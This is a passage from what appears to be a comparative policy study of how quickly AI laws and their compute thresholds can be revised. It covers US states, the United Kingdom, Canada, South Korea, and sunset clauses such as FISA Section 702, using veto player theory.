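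None of these laws clearly lets officials change the compute threshold on their own. California's legislature considered giving this power to an agency and a board in 2024, and to the attorney general in 2025. The governor vetoed SB 1047, which contained the first proposal, and legislators dropped the second to win support for SB 53. Fifteen months after that compromise, changing the threshold still requires the approval of both chambers and the governor, as passing the original law did.

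### The cost of different state laws

In state capitals, as in the fight over preemption, business groups object that differing laws burden firms. The Business Software Alliance, an industry association, opposed California's audit laws because they would create a separate state system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The law firm Skadden shared the concern about fragmentation, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state rules.

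The objection applies more strongly to Colorado's law, which covers ordinary employers, than to those of California, New York and Illinois, whose main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The three laws also share many definitions, so Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a "de facto national compliance standard". According to Dougherty (2026), Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market. California's SB 53 also lets the state's emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule, which would spare developers some duplicate reports if Congress passed one.

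Supporters reply that states can test rules that other governments then copy or avoid. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls SB 53 an experiment that can provide real-world evidence for federal policy. States have copied each other's texts, and federal drafters have drawn on them too. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 used the same 10²⁶ threshold, $500 million revenue line and definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53.

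So far, however, legislators have copied rules before seeing the results. Hochul agreed to follow California's text before SB 53 had taken effect, and Illinois passed its law less than five months after it did. California's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027. Colorado's experience shows how much opposition a broad law can meet, but not whether the duty of care would have reduced discrimination, because nobody ever had to comply with that duty.

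Shared definitions also make some revisions harder. If California raised its threshold to 10²⁷, developers would gain little, because New York and Illinois would still cover their models at 10²⁶. Raising the threshold in all three states would take the agreement of six chambers and three governors. Lowering it takes only one state, because a developer that has to publish a safety plan for a model in California has in effect published it for the whole country.

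## The United Kingdom and Canada: parliaments with few veto points

In Britain, a prime minister stays in office only with the support of the House of Commons, so a party with a majority there controls both the government and the chamber with the final say on legislation. Britain therefore has no equivalent of an American governor, who can veto a bill that the legislature wants. Veto player theory predicts more change where fewer players have to agree, which implies that Britain can revise its laws faster than the EU or the United States. Canada inherited the same system. Yet Britain still had no general law on AI safety in December 2026, and Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025.

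### Why British governments meet few vetoes

The Commons' rules give government business priority on most sitting days, so ministers decide which bills MPs debate and when they vote. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in July 2024, so it could lose the votes of dozens of its own MPs and still pass a bill.

The House of Lords, most of whose members are appointed for life, can amend a bill or vote it down. Under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, the Commons can then pass most bills without the Lords' consent in the next session, after a delay of about a year. The Commons last did this in 2004, to ban hunting with dogs. Judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can declare that it breaches human rights, but it stays in force unless Parliament changes it.

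When nobody blocks a bill, this system can pass it very quickly. On Saturday 12 April 2025, the UK government introduced a bill to take control of the Scunthorpe steelworks, and it became law the same day.

### Three years for the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act requires social media platforms and search engines to deal with illegal content and protect children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. The government introduced the bill on 17 March 2022 and it became law on 26 October 2023, just over 19 months later. That is longer than the 17-month average for EU laws that pass at first reading, although the Conservatives had a comfortable majority throughout.

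Most of the trouble came from inside the governing party. In July 2022 Boris Johnson announced his resignation as prime minister, and ministers removed the bill from the Commons timetable. Some Conservatives thought that its duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults threatened free speech. The bill waited while Liz Truss and then Rishi Sunak took over, and Sunak's government removed those duties before the Commons passed the bill in January 2023. Tsebelis would count one veto player for the whole period. West and Lee's complaint that such models treat a party as one person applies well here, since the party changed leaders twice and its position changed too.

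Ofcom then had to write codes of practice telling companies how to comply. The duties on illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025, exactly three years after the bill's introduction. By then the Act had a gap, because its drafters had planned for search engines and services where users share content with each other, and ChatGPT appeared while the bill was still in Parliament.

### Copyright and the Lords

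The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 shows how much a determined House of Lords can do. The bill dealt mostly with data protection and digital identity, but Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the Lords, used it to demand that AI developers disclose which copyrighted works they train on. The government was still consulting on a plan to let developers use such works unless the owner opted out, and did not want to settle the question in this bill.

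On 12 May 2025 peers backed Kidron's amendment by 272 to 125. The Commons rejected it, and peers passed three new versions by 4 June. Their position was stronger than usual because the bill had started in the Lords, and the Parliament Acts do not cover such bills. To override them, ministers would have had to reintroduce the bill in the Commons. But peers have no electoral mandate and rarely hold out to the end of a dispute. They gave way on 11 June, and the bill became law eight days later.

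The fight delayed the government by about a month. The Lords could make it study AI and copyright but had no power to force a decision. At their insistence, the Act committed ministers to publishing a report on the subject and an economic assessment within nine months. The government published both, but a minister told the Lords on 26 March 2026 that it had "not as yet found a solution that will address all the concerns", according to the debate record on Parallel Parliament (2026).

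### Changing statutes by ministerial order

British ministers make most of their rules through statutory instruments. An Act gives a minister the power to make regulations on some subject, and the minister then writes them. Parliament can accept or reject the text but cannot amend it.

Under the negative procedure, which covers most instruments that Parliament examines, the regulations take effect unless either House votes against them, normally within 40 days. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must vote in favour. The Act that grants the power to make regulations also sets which procedure applies, often years before anyone knows what the regulations will contain.

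Some Acts go further and let ministers amend statutes by regulation, using what lawyers call Henry VIII powers. The Online Safety Act contains several, including one to amend its list of priority offences, the crimes that platforms have to actively prevent. In October 2025 the government laid draft regulations before Parliament to add two offences to the list: sending people unsolicited nude images and encouraging serious self-harm. Both Houses approved them, and the change took effect on 8 January 2026, less than three months after the draft was laid. Parliament had taken nineteen months to pass the Act itself.

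Parliament very rarely rejects statutory instruments. The Commons last voted one down in 1979, over paraffin prices, and the Lords have done so only a handful of times. The Lords are formally stronger here than on bills, because the Parliament Acts do not apply to statutory instruments and a vote against one is final. In October 2015 peers used this power to delay cuts to tax credits, and the government abandoned them. A review it commissioned then proposed ending the Lords' veto over instruments, but ministers never carried out the proposal. Peers know that using the veto often would put it at risk.

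In November 2021, two Lords committees argued that governments increasingly pass skeleton bills and leave the real policy to regulations, which Parliament can barely influence. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee made this criticism in *Democracy Denied?*, and the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee made it in *Government by Diktat*.

### The chatbot power of 2026

The dispute resumed after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people. Ofcom investigated X, where Grok answers users publicly, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Ministers explained the gap in a letter to peers (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). The Act covers a chatbot that searches the internet or lets users share content with each other, but not one that answers only from its own model.

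In March 2026 the government proposed a new section 216A of the Online Safety Act, which would let a minister amend the Act by affirmative regulations to cover illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI in serious crime. It added the clause to the Crime and Policing Bill, which had been in Parliament since February 2025 and had already passed the Commons. The bill became law on 29 April, 58 days after the government set out its case for the clause.

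The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee had published its *33rd Report* (2025) on the bill the previous September, before the clause existed. In *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny*, a briefing for the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, England and Fox (2026) object to both the timing and the breadth of the clause. It lets ministers change any provision of the Act as long as the purpose is connected with those AI risks. The clause lists examples of what regulations may include, but these do not limit the power. Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, noted that a minister could use it to create new criminal offences for users. In the Lords, one peer described the clause as Henry VIII powers "to the power of 10" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

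*UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) quotes Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, who argued that fitting chatbots into a crime bill limited the power to illegal content and left out problems such as addiction and mental health. Critics also told Yan that companies would find it easier to lobby a few ministers than hundreds of MPs. Owen Bennett, formerly of Ofcom, thought the Act would survive only if the government could say that public opinion had brought it about, and that letting a minister amend it would undermine that claim.

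The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) defends letting ministers set duties for chatbots by regulation. It argues that chatbots change quickly and that some escape regulation only because of technicalities in how they work. Ministers did not yet have the evidence to write detailed duties into the bill, and they did not want to wait for "another suitable bill" once they had it. It adds that the power serves a limited purpose, that the expected duties resemble ones Parliament has already approved for other services, and that both Houses must vote on the regulations.

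The limit on what ministers can use the power for restricts them enough to answer the most alarmed critics. The argument that regulations are faster is weaker. England and Fox point out that Parliament could pass a short bill on one subject within weeks, or even days. A court can also strike down regulations, though not an Act, if they exceed the minister's powers or breach human rights, and a lawsuit can take up the time saved by not passing an Act.

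Ministers have not hurried either. On 8 December 2026, 223 days after the power became law, they opened a consultation on which services to cover and what to require of them. It closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations will go to Parliament later that year, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) from DCMS, the department for digital and culture. The EU's ban on AI systems that make such images began to apply six days before the consultation opened. The ban is narrower than Britain's planned rules, and the Crime and Policing Act directly outlawed AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. But the EU, which has far more veto points, finished its rule on Grok-style systems first.

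A second power, over children's access to online services, became law on the same day, and ministers acted on it faster. Peers had voted to require ministers to ban under-16s from social media. The government replaced the ban with a broad power to restrict access by regulation, and accepted a timetable after more exchanges between the Houses. According to DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2026), ministers had to publish a progress statement within three months and then aim to lay the first regulations within a year, with a six-month backstop. Telecompaper's *UK govt confirms initial 11 social media sites* reports that they announced a ban in June and laid the regulations by 8 December, to apply from 26 May 2027.

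So when one set of regulations was before Parliament, the government had only started asking how to write the other. The comparison is imperfect, because the consultation on children was under way before the power existed, and parents and peers were pressing hard for a ban. Still, ministers produced rules in about seven months under the power with a deadline, but not under the one that left the timing to them. The EU's power over its compute threshold also has no deadline.

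### The common test: user-number thresholds

Britain has no AI safety law with a compute threshold, but the Online Safety Act uses similar thresholds based on user numbers. The Act puts the largest services into categories with extra duties, and regulations set these thresholds. A platform falls into Category 1, the strictest, if it has more than 34 million monthly UK users and recommends content to them. If it also lets users forward or share content, the threshold drops to 7 million.

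Ofcom researched the numbers and published its advice to the government in March 2024. Ministers laid the draft regulations before Parliament in December, both Houses approved them, and they became law about ten weeks later, in late February 2025. An update by the same route would need the agreement of the responsible minister, the Commons, where the minister's party already has a majority, and the Lords, who almost never refuse. These regulations need a majority of those voting in each House, whereas an EU delegated act on the compute threshold needs no vote in favour.

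| Route | Example | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Act | Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 | One day |
| Late clause in a bill already in Parliament | The chatbot power, section 216A | 58 days |
| Affirmative regulations | User-number thresholds | About ten weeks |
| Ordinary Act | Online Safety Act 2023 | 588 days |
| Code of practice | Ofcom's additional safety measures | 504 days from first consultation to the minister's desk, with review by Parliament still to come |

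The last row is surprising because a code sits below the statute and the regulations and should be easier to change. Ofcom began consulting on new measures on 30 June 2025 (Ofcom, *Online Safety*, 2025) and submitted the amended codes more than 16 months later, on 16 November 2026 (DCMS, *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice*, 2026). Consultation takes time even when nobody has a veto, and Ofcom must expect companies to challenge its work in court.

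The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the user-number thresholds in court, arguing that Category 1 duties would force it to verify the identity of volunteer editors. The High Court dismissed the case in August 2025, but Ofcom had already postponed its list of categorised services because of it. The thresholds had become law in ten weeks, but months later Ofcom still had not named any service they applied to.

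The regulations also disappointed some of the people who had written the law. During the bill's passage, peers had won a change that allowed ministers to put small but dangerous sites into Category 1 because of their features alone. Ministers followed Ofcom's advice and set a minimum number of users anyway, and Parliament could not amend the regulations.

### The AI bill that the government never published

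Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's legislative programme, repeated the aim. Ministers then postponed the bill, at first to wait for the new US administration's position. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a Commons committee warned in August 2023, under the previous government, that without a bill in that year's programme Britain would have no AI law until the end of 2025. The delay has now lasted a year beyond that date.

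The government found time for other bills. Its plans in May 2026 included a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would set up controlled environments for testing AI systems (IT Brief UK). In a Lords debate on 4 June, one peer said the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated" on AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far the rules should go.

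Pressure grew that autumn. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs with a Labour majority, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which found that the country "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". The AI Security Institute tests models only with developers' agreement. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or halt a release.

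The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a UK AI law on 6 December. He feared that developers would respond by withholding their most advanced models from Britain (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed a legal requirement to test models before release. Officials worried that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Reynolds said that making AI risks go away is "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

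On this view, the real veto players are companies in California. The worry has some basis, because Britain is a much smaller market than the EU and its early access depends on their goodwill. But the EU has imposed duties on the same developers, and most of them signed its code of practice and kept selling there. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A law limited to models on sale would also threaten the institute less than one that demanded access before release.

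Ministers have meanwhile taken a narrower route. In October the AI minister, Narayan (2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*), told MPs that Britain could not rely solely on the companies to assess the risks, and that the government would consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that a week later the government tabled an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents, with the details left to regulations. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If so, the government may gain some of the powers of a frontier AI law, which it considers unworkable, after far less debate.

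### Canada's lost AI bill

Canada has more veto points than Britain. Its courts can strike down statutes, its appointed Senate can reject bills, and the provinces have their own powers. None of these stopped the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which never got past a House of Commons committee.

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act on 16 June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias. The bill left the cabinet to define "high-impact" by regulation. Judged by the number of veto points, this would have been one of the easiest definitions anywhere to change, since Canadian regulations normally need no vote in Parliament. Critics objected that MPs were voting on an outline, and in late 2023 the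 government proposed amendments listing the types of system that would count as high-impact.

Justin Trudeau's Liberals won fewer than half the seats in 2021. Until September 2024, they had an agreement with the New Democrats, a smaller left-wing party, to keep them in office, but it did not cover every clause of every bill. The opposition parties could outvote the Liberals in committee, and they disagreed with the government about both privacy and AI. MPs started hearing witnesses in September 2023 and were still working through the bill's clauses a year later. Because the bill combined the AI rules with a privacy law, both depended on the same negotiations, much as the machinery dispute held up the EU's postponement.

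The bill then ran out of time. From late September 2024, a dispute over documents about a green technology fund took up nearly all the time in the Commons, because questions about MPs' privileges come before other business. A majority government could have cut off the debate, but the Liberals had a minority and no other party would help them. On 6 January 2025, Trudeau announced that he would resign, and Parliament was prorogued, which ended the session and any government bills that had not passed. An election in April removed any chance of reviving the bill in the same Parliament.

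Canada's Bill C-27, which contained the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, was before Parliament for 935 days. At the 2010 to 2024 pace, the compute used in the largest training runs would have grown 35- to 62-fold in that time.

Ontario is a rough comparison, since it uses the same parliamentary system and its government had a majority. The government introduced a bill on public bodies' use of AI in May 2024, and it became law that November, after 196 days. The subject was narrower and less disputed, which accounts for part of the difference.

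Mark Carney's Liberals won the federal election but again fell short of a majority. In May 2025 Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. Solomon said the bill would not return in its old form and that the government would emphasize AI's economic benefits over regulation. In the meantime, developers could follow a voluntary code that the previous government published in 2023.

In Canada, a government that wanted an AI law lacked the votes and the time to pass one, a failure the theory explains well. Britain's Labour government had the votes, control of the timetable and a manifesto promise, but in more than two years it did not publish a draft. Because Britain has few veto points, nobody could stop the government from legislating, but nobody else could start the process either. The California and New York legislatures can send their governors bills the governors did not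 ask for. British MPs who want an AI law have to persuade the ministers who control the timetable, or wait for a government bill that they can amend.

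## South Korea: a president and a single-chamber legislature

Any ten of the 300 members of South Korea's National Assembly can introduce a bill, and so can the government. The current Assembly received 477 bills that mention AI in the 29 months after it opened in May 2024, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term, according to 박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, a report in the newspaper Electronic Times. Most of these bills will probably fail, but one set became the AI Basic Act.

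### Who can stop a bill

Like the United States, South Korea has an elected president with a veto, but its legislature has only one chamber. A bill goes first to the committee for its subject and then to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks it against the constitution and other laws. Either committee can delay it for months. The full National Assembly then decides by simple majority.

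Since 2012, special rules have let the minority delay contested bills but not block them. If a committee refuses to act, three-fifths of its members, or of the whole Assembly, can put the bill on a fast track, which under the 2012 rules took up to 330 days. A third of the members can demand unlimited debate on the floor, but 180 votes can end it after 24 hours. Otherwise, debate can last until the session closes, and the Assembly votes at the start of the next one. Unlike the US filibuster, this procedure can't kill a bill.

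On 1 October 2026 the Assembly passed a bill that fines companies up to 5% of operating profit for repeated fatal accidents. It passed 161 to 52 over the objections of the conservative People Power Party (박, 2026, *'반복 산재 땐 영업이익 5% 과징금'…산안법, 野 반대에도 본회의 통과*). The 161 votes were about 54% of the seats, which would not be enough to end a filibuster in the US Senate.

The president has 15 days to veto a bill after receiving it, and the Assembly can override the veto by a vote of two-thirds of the members present. The Constitutional Court can strike down a law if six of its nine judges agree, but only after someone brings a case.

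South Korea and the United States both have presidential systems, but in Tsebelis's terms South Korea has two veto players, the president and the Assembly, one fewer than the United States. The distance between the two has narrowed sharply. The conservative president Yoon Suk Yeol faced an opposition with 192 seats from 2024, eight short of two-thirds. He vetoed 25 bills, and the Assembly overrode none of them. Lee Jae Myung, whose Democratic Party leads the Assembly's majority, won the presidency in June 2025. Korean parties vote as disciplined blocs, so the president and the Assembly now come close to acting as one player.

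### Nineteen bills and a political crisis

박 reported for the news site MyDaily that the first AI bill dates from July 2020. In February 2023 a subcommittee approved a merged bill, which civil society groups opposed because it would have let companies release AI products first and face rules later. The full committee never voted on the merged bill, and it lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

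Members of the new Assembly introduced 19 AI bills, five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both (law firm Shin & Kim, *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과*, 2024). The science committee merged them into one text and approved it unanimously on 26 November 2024, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

A week later, on 3 December, Yoon declared martial law. The Assembly voted it down within hours and impeached him on 14 December. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved the AI bill on 17 December, and the Assembly passed it on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The next day the Assembly impeached the acting president, Han Duck-soo, who had vetoed six other bills the week before. His successor, Choi Sang-mok, did not veto the AI bill, and it became law on 21 January 2025.

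The veto players were the same for the six bills that Han stopped and for the AI bill. The two sides were fighting over who should run the country, but they largely agreed on AI. This is good evidence for Tsebelis's emphasis on the distance between veto players' positions over the number of veto players.

The Act took at most 236 days from the opening of the Assembly to promulgation, while the EU's took almost 39 months. This comparison overstates South Korea's speed, because its legislators settled much less. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) announced that the Act would not apply for a year, and its officials used that year to write the details.

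### The threshold in the enforcement decree

The Act regulates three kinds of AI. High-impact AI affects people's safety or rights in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, which providers must label. High-performance AI is trained with a very large amount of computation. Its developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, prepare for safety incidents and report the results to the ministry. On 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect, officials called these safety duties a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The claim is doubtful because comparable EU duties had applied since August 2025.

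Article 32 of the statute applies to systems above a compute threshold that the president sets by decree. The president and cabinet ministers issue this decree without a vote in the Assembly, but the constitution requires the statute to define the scope of what it delegates.

The decree's compute threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Cooley (2026), which relied on the ministry's notice of the draft. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and basic rights. A model above the compute threshold can therefore fall outside the rules. Officials reportedly said in January 2026 that no model yet met all the conditions, although Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 is more than four times the compute threshold.

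By the common test, a new number would need these steps:

1. The science ministry drafts the change and consults other ministries.
2. It publishes the draft for comment, normally for at least 40 days.
3. Government reviewers examine the burden on business and the legality of the text.
4. The Cabinet discusses it, and the president signs it.

Because the president appoints the ministers, this route has in effect one veto player. The ministry published the original decree for comment on 12 November 2025, and it took effect 71 days later. The ministry published an amendment for comment on 21 May 2026, which was due to take effect 61 days later, on 21 July. A new threshold could become law in about two months. At their 2010 to 2024 growth rate, the largest training runs would grow by roughly a quarter to a third in that time. An EU delegated act normally takes longer, and Parliament or the Council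 can object to it.

The National Assembly can examine a decree and ask the government to change it, but it can overrule the decree only by passing a statute, which the president may veto. In 2015 the Assembly passed a bill that would have strengthened its power to demand changes to decrees. President Park Geun-hye vetoed it, and members of her own party stayed away from the vote on overriding her veto.

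Baker Botts, a law firm, describes a draft ministerial notice that also uses the compute threshold, and a minister can revise a notice without going to the Cabinet. But neither a decree nor a notice can drop training compute as the basis of Article 32. If a developer built a dangerous model with little computation, the government could lower the threshold for everyone, but it could not single out that model, which the European Commission can do.

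In August 2026 Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues proposed letting the state designate high-risk models individually. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) lists the proposal among nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act that members introduced between 22 June and 3 August. Seven had gone to the science committee by then, and the other two were still under public notice.

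### The amendments so far

The Korea Legislation Research Institute's official English edition of the Act (KLRI, 2026) lists two amending laws up to January 2026, and another followed in October. The table also includes the change to the decree.

| Change | When it became law or took effect | Revision time | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act No. 21065 | Promulgated 1 October 2025 | About two weeks | Almost certainly adjusted the Act to a reorganisation of ministries |
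| Act No. 21311 | Promulgated 20 January 2026 | Less than a year | Renamed the presidential AI committee; gave a legal basis to research institutes, public-sector use of AI and help for vulnerable groups |
| Decree amendment | Due to take effect 21 July 2026 | About two months | Set out details for the January amendment, such as which groups count as vulnerable |
| Training-data amendment | Cabinet approval 13 October 2026; applies from April 2027 | At most 21 months | Requires government projects to share their AI training data |

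The revision times for the January and October amendments are upper limits, counted from the day the AI Basic Act itself became law.

The Assembly merged nine bills into the January amendment and passed it on 30 December 2025, according to a ministry statement summarised by MLex (2025). The amendment included measures to prepare for artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most tasks (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*). The parts that needed no further rules took effect on 22 January, and the rest took effect on 21 July with the amended decree (Shin & Kim, 2026, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고*). The decree counted job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region among the vulnerable groups, on the grounds that they have less access to expensive AI services.

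The October amendment requires training data from government projects to be put on AI Hub, a public platform. It makes exceptions for trade secrets, personal data, copyright and national security (김, 2026, *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대…국무회의 통과*). The science ministry still has to write the detailed rules.

None of the reported changes tightened or loosened the duties on high-impact or high-performance AI. Merging bills works well for provisions that few members oppose, and the committee can leave the rest for later. The ministry is handling the harder provisions separately. In late March 2026, two months after the Act took effect, it set up a group of about 50 people, with separate divisions for academics and legal experts, industry, and civil society. A smaller group began drafting articles in September, and the ministry planned to pursue changes in the last quarter of the year, according to *AI기본법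 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026). An official at the agency running the work said the agency might write two versions of an article where opinions were sharply divided.

The presidential AI committee has also tried to slow the introduction of new laws. On 6 November 2026 it told ministries to consider amending the Basic Act or existing laws before proposing new ones. It made an exception for defence and security, which the Basic Act does not cover and for which the government plans separate legislation (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

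### The grace period for fines

Companies that break certain rules, such as the duty to tell users they are dealing with AI, face fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). A developer that neglects its safety duties would normally first get an order to correct the problem, and be fined only if it ignored the order.

The ministry decided not to impose these fines for at least a year from January 2026. The duties still apply during that time, but officials advise companies instead of punishing them. They planned to open investigations only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* traces the delay to the draft decree of September 2025, which mentioned a possible grace period to limit confusion and the burden on companies. Many smaller firms were not ready, and the final decree was issued only when the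 Act took effect.

In spring 2025 Hwang Jung-a, a Democratic Party member, proposed a bill to postpone the duties for three years, but the Assembly did not adopt it. The ministry then gave companies part of that relief without a vote. The EU, by contrast, had to amend its AI Act to postpone its high-risk rules.

A ministry can also easily withdraw relief that it granted alone. Companies have no legal guarantee that the grace period will last, and it can end as early as January 2027. If the Assembly has not amended the disputed articles by then, officials will have to either start fining companies under rules that the ministry is rewriting or extend the grace period again.

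### Objections from companies and rights groups

Companies complain above all that they cannot tell whether the Act covers them. CCIA (2025), an American trade association for technology companies, asked for more precise definitions and objected to how the draft decree identified high-impact AI and required impact assessments. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, argues that broad definitions cover ordinary tools and that compute thresholds are too crude. A system that is both high-impact and high-performance has to meet two sets of requirements.

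The ministry still finalised the decree largely as drafted, according to MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. It offered the grace period, a help desk and guidelines instead, and companies can ask it to confirm whether their systems count as high-impact. These measures help with individual cases, but 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that companies were still raising concerns about the criteria for high-impact AI six months after the Act took effect.

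In January 2026, Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, and other rights groups said the Act's protection for "users" mostly benefits the hospitals, banks and public bodies that use AI, and leaves out the patients and loan applicants whom the AI affects. They also objected that the Act bans no uses of AI. The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, criticised the decree for defining high-impact AI unclearly. The ministry replied that the law would reduce legal uncertainty, and said it would keep clarifying the rules through guidelines. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, 양 (2025) places the Act between the European and American models, with more weight on promoting industry.

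Both camps object to a statute that left the hard choices to officials, but officials can change the rules faster than the Assembly can, and that helps companies more. Acting on its own, the ministry can narrow a definition, hold back fines or publish a friendlier guideline. The executive could also widen the law, because the Act lets the president add high-impact areas by decree, which the EU can do only by passing a law. But a decree cannot create a right that is not in the Act. A bill that Cha Ji-ho and other members introduced in September 2026 would let people demand an explanation or review of a decision made by AI (김, 2026, *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화*). It has to pass both committee stages and the full Assembly.

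## Laws that expire unless renewed

A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A deadlock therefore ends the rule, whereas it would leave an ordinary law in place. To keep the rule, supporters have to win again at every veto point, and opponents can end it by blocking renewal at any one of them.

Legislators often add an end date to win over colleagues who doubt a bill, as the sponsors of the draft Great American AI Act did with its three-year limit.

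### Who gains from an end date

In the earlier example, a rule stood at 3 on the scale of strictness, and four players with ideal points at 2, 4, 5 and 8 could not agree to change it. Suppose the rule is about to expire, which would leave no rule, or 0 on the scale. The player at 2 is two points from that outcome, so it accepts anything between 0 and 4. The other three also accept everything in that range. The expiry date therefore breaks the gridlock, but the new rule depends on who proposes it. The player at 8 would propose just under 4, which is stricter than the old rule, and the player at 2 would propose 2, which is looser.

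A fifth player might want no rule, which puts its ideal point at 0. This player can only stop a permanent rule from becoming stricter, but it can get rid of a rule that has an end date by refusing to vote for anything.

When a law expires unless renewed, bargaining power shifts to whoever minds the lapse least. Even a senator who would like the rule renewed can withhold a vote and ask for something unrelated in return.

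### Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. A special court approves the procedures for up to a year at a time, and the agencies need no separate order for each target. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans who are in contact with those foreigners, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant.

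Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an end date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that every renewal set a new end date and that Congress has generally used renewals to amend the law. In 2024 it banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target and required FBI staff, with limited exceptions, to get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before searching for an American's information. The FBI's own count of such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community site anoni.net. The sunset explains only part of this drop, because the 2024 law wrote into law approval procedures that the FBI already had.

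The 2024 renewal ran until 20 April 2026. House leaders failed to pass a longer renewal early on 17 April, so Congress extended the law by ten days. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. To satisfy Republican hardliners, House leaders planned to merge the bill with a ban on a central bank digital currency. ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026) quotes John Thune, the Senate majority leader, as saying the merged bill would be "very, very hard" for the Senate to pass. On 30 April Congress extended the law to 12 June instead.

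In the weeks before that date, negotiators seemed close to a three-year deal with moderate reforms, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Then President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats said they would not renew the law while Pulte was the choice. ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026), a trade association's bulletin, reports that Trump also tied any extension to an election bill.

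On 11 June the House rejected an extension of Section 702 to 2 July in a 198 to 218 vote. Most Democrats opposed the extension, as did conservatives who wanted reforms (Axios, *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline*, 2026). Section 702 lapsed the following night, for the first time since 2008.

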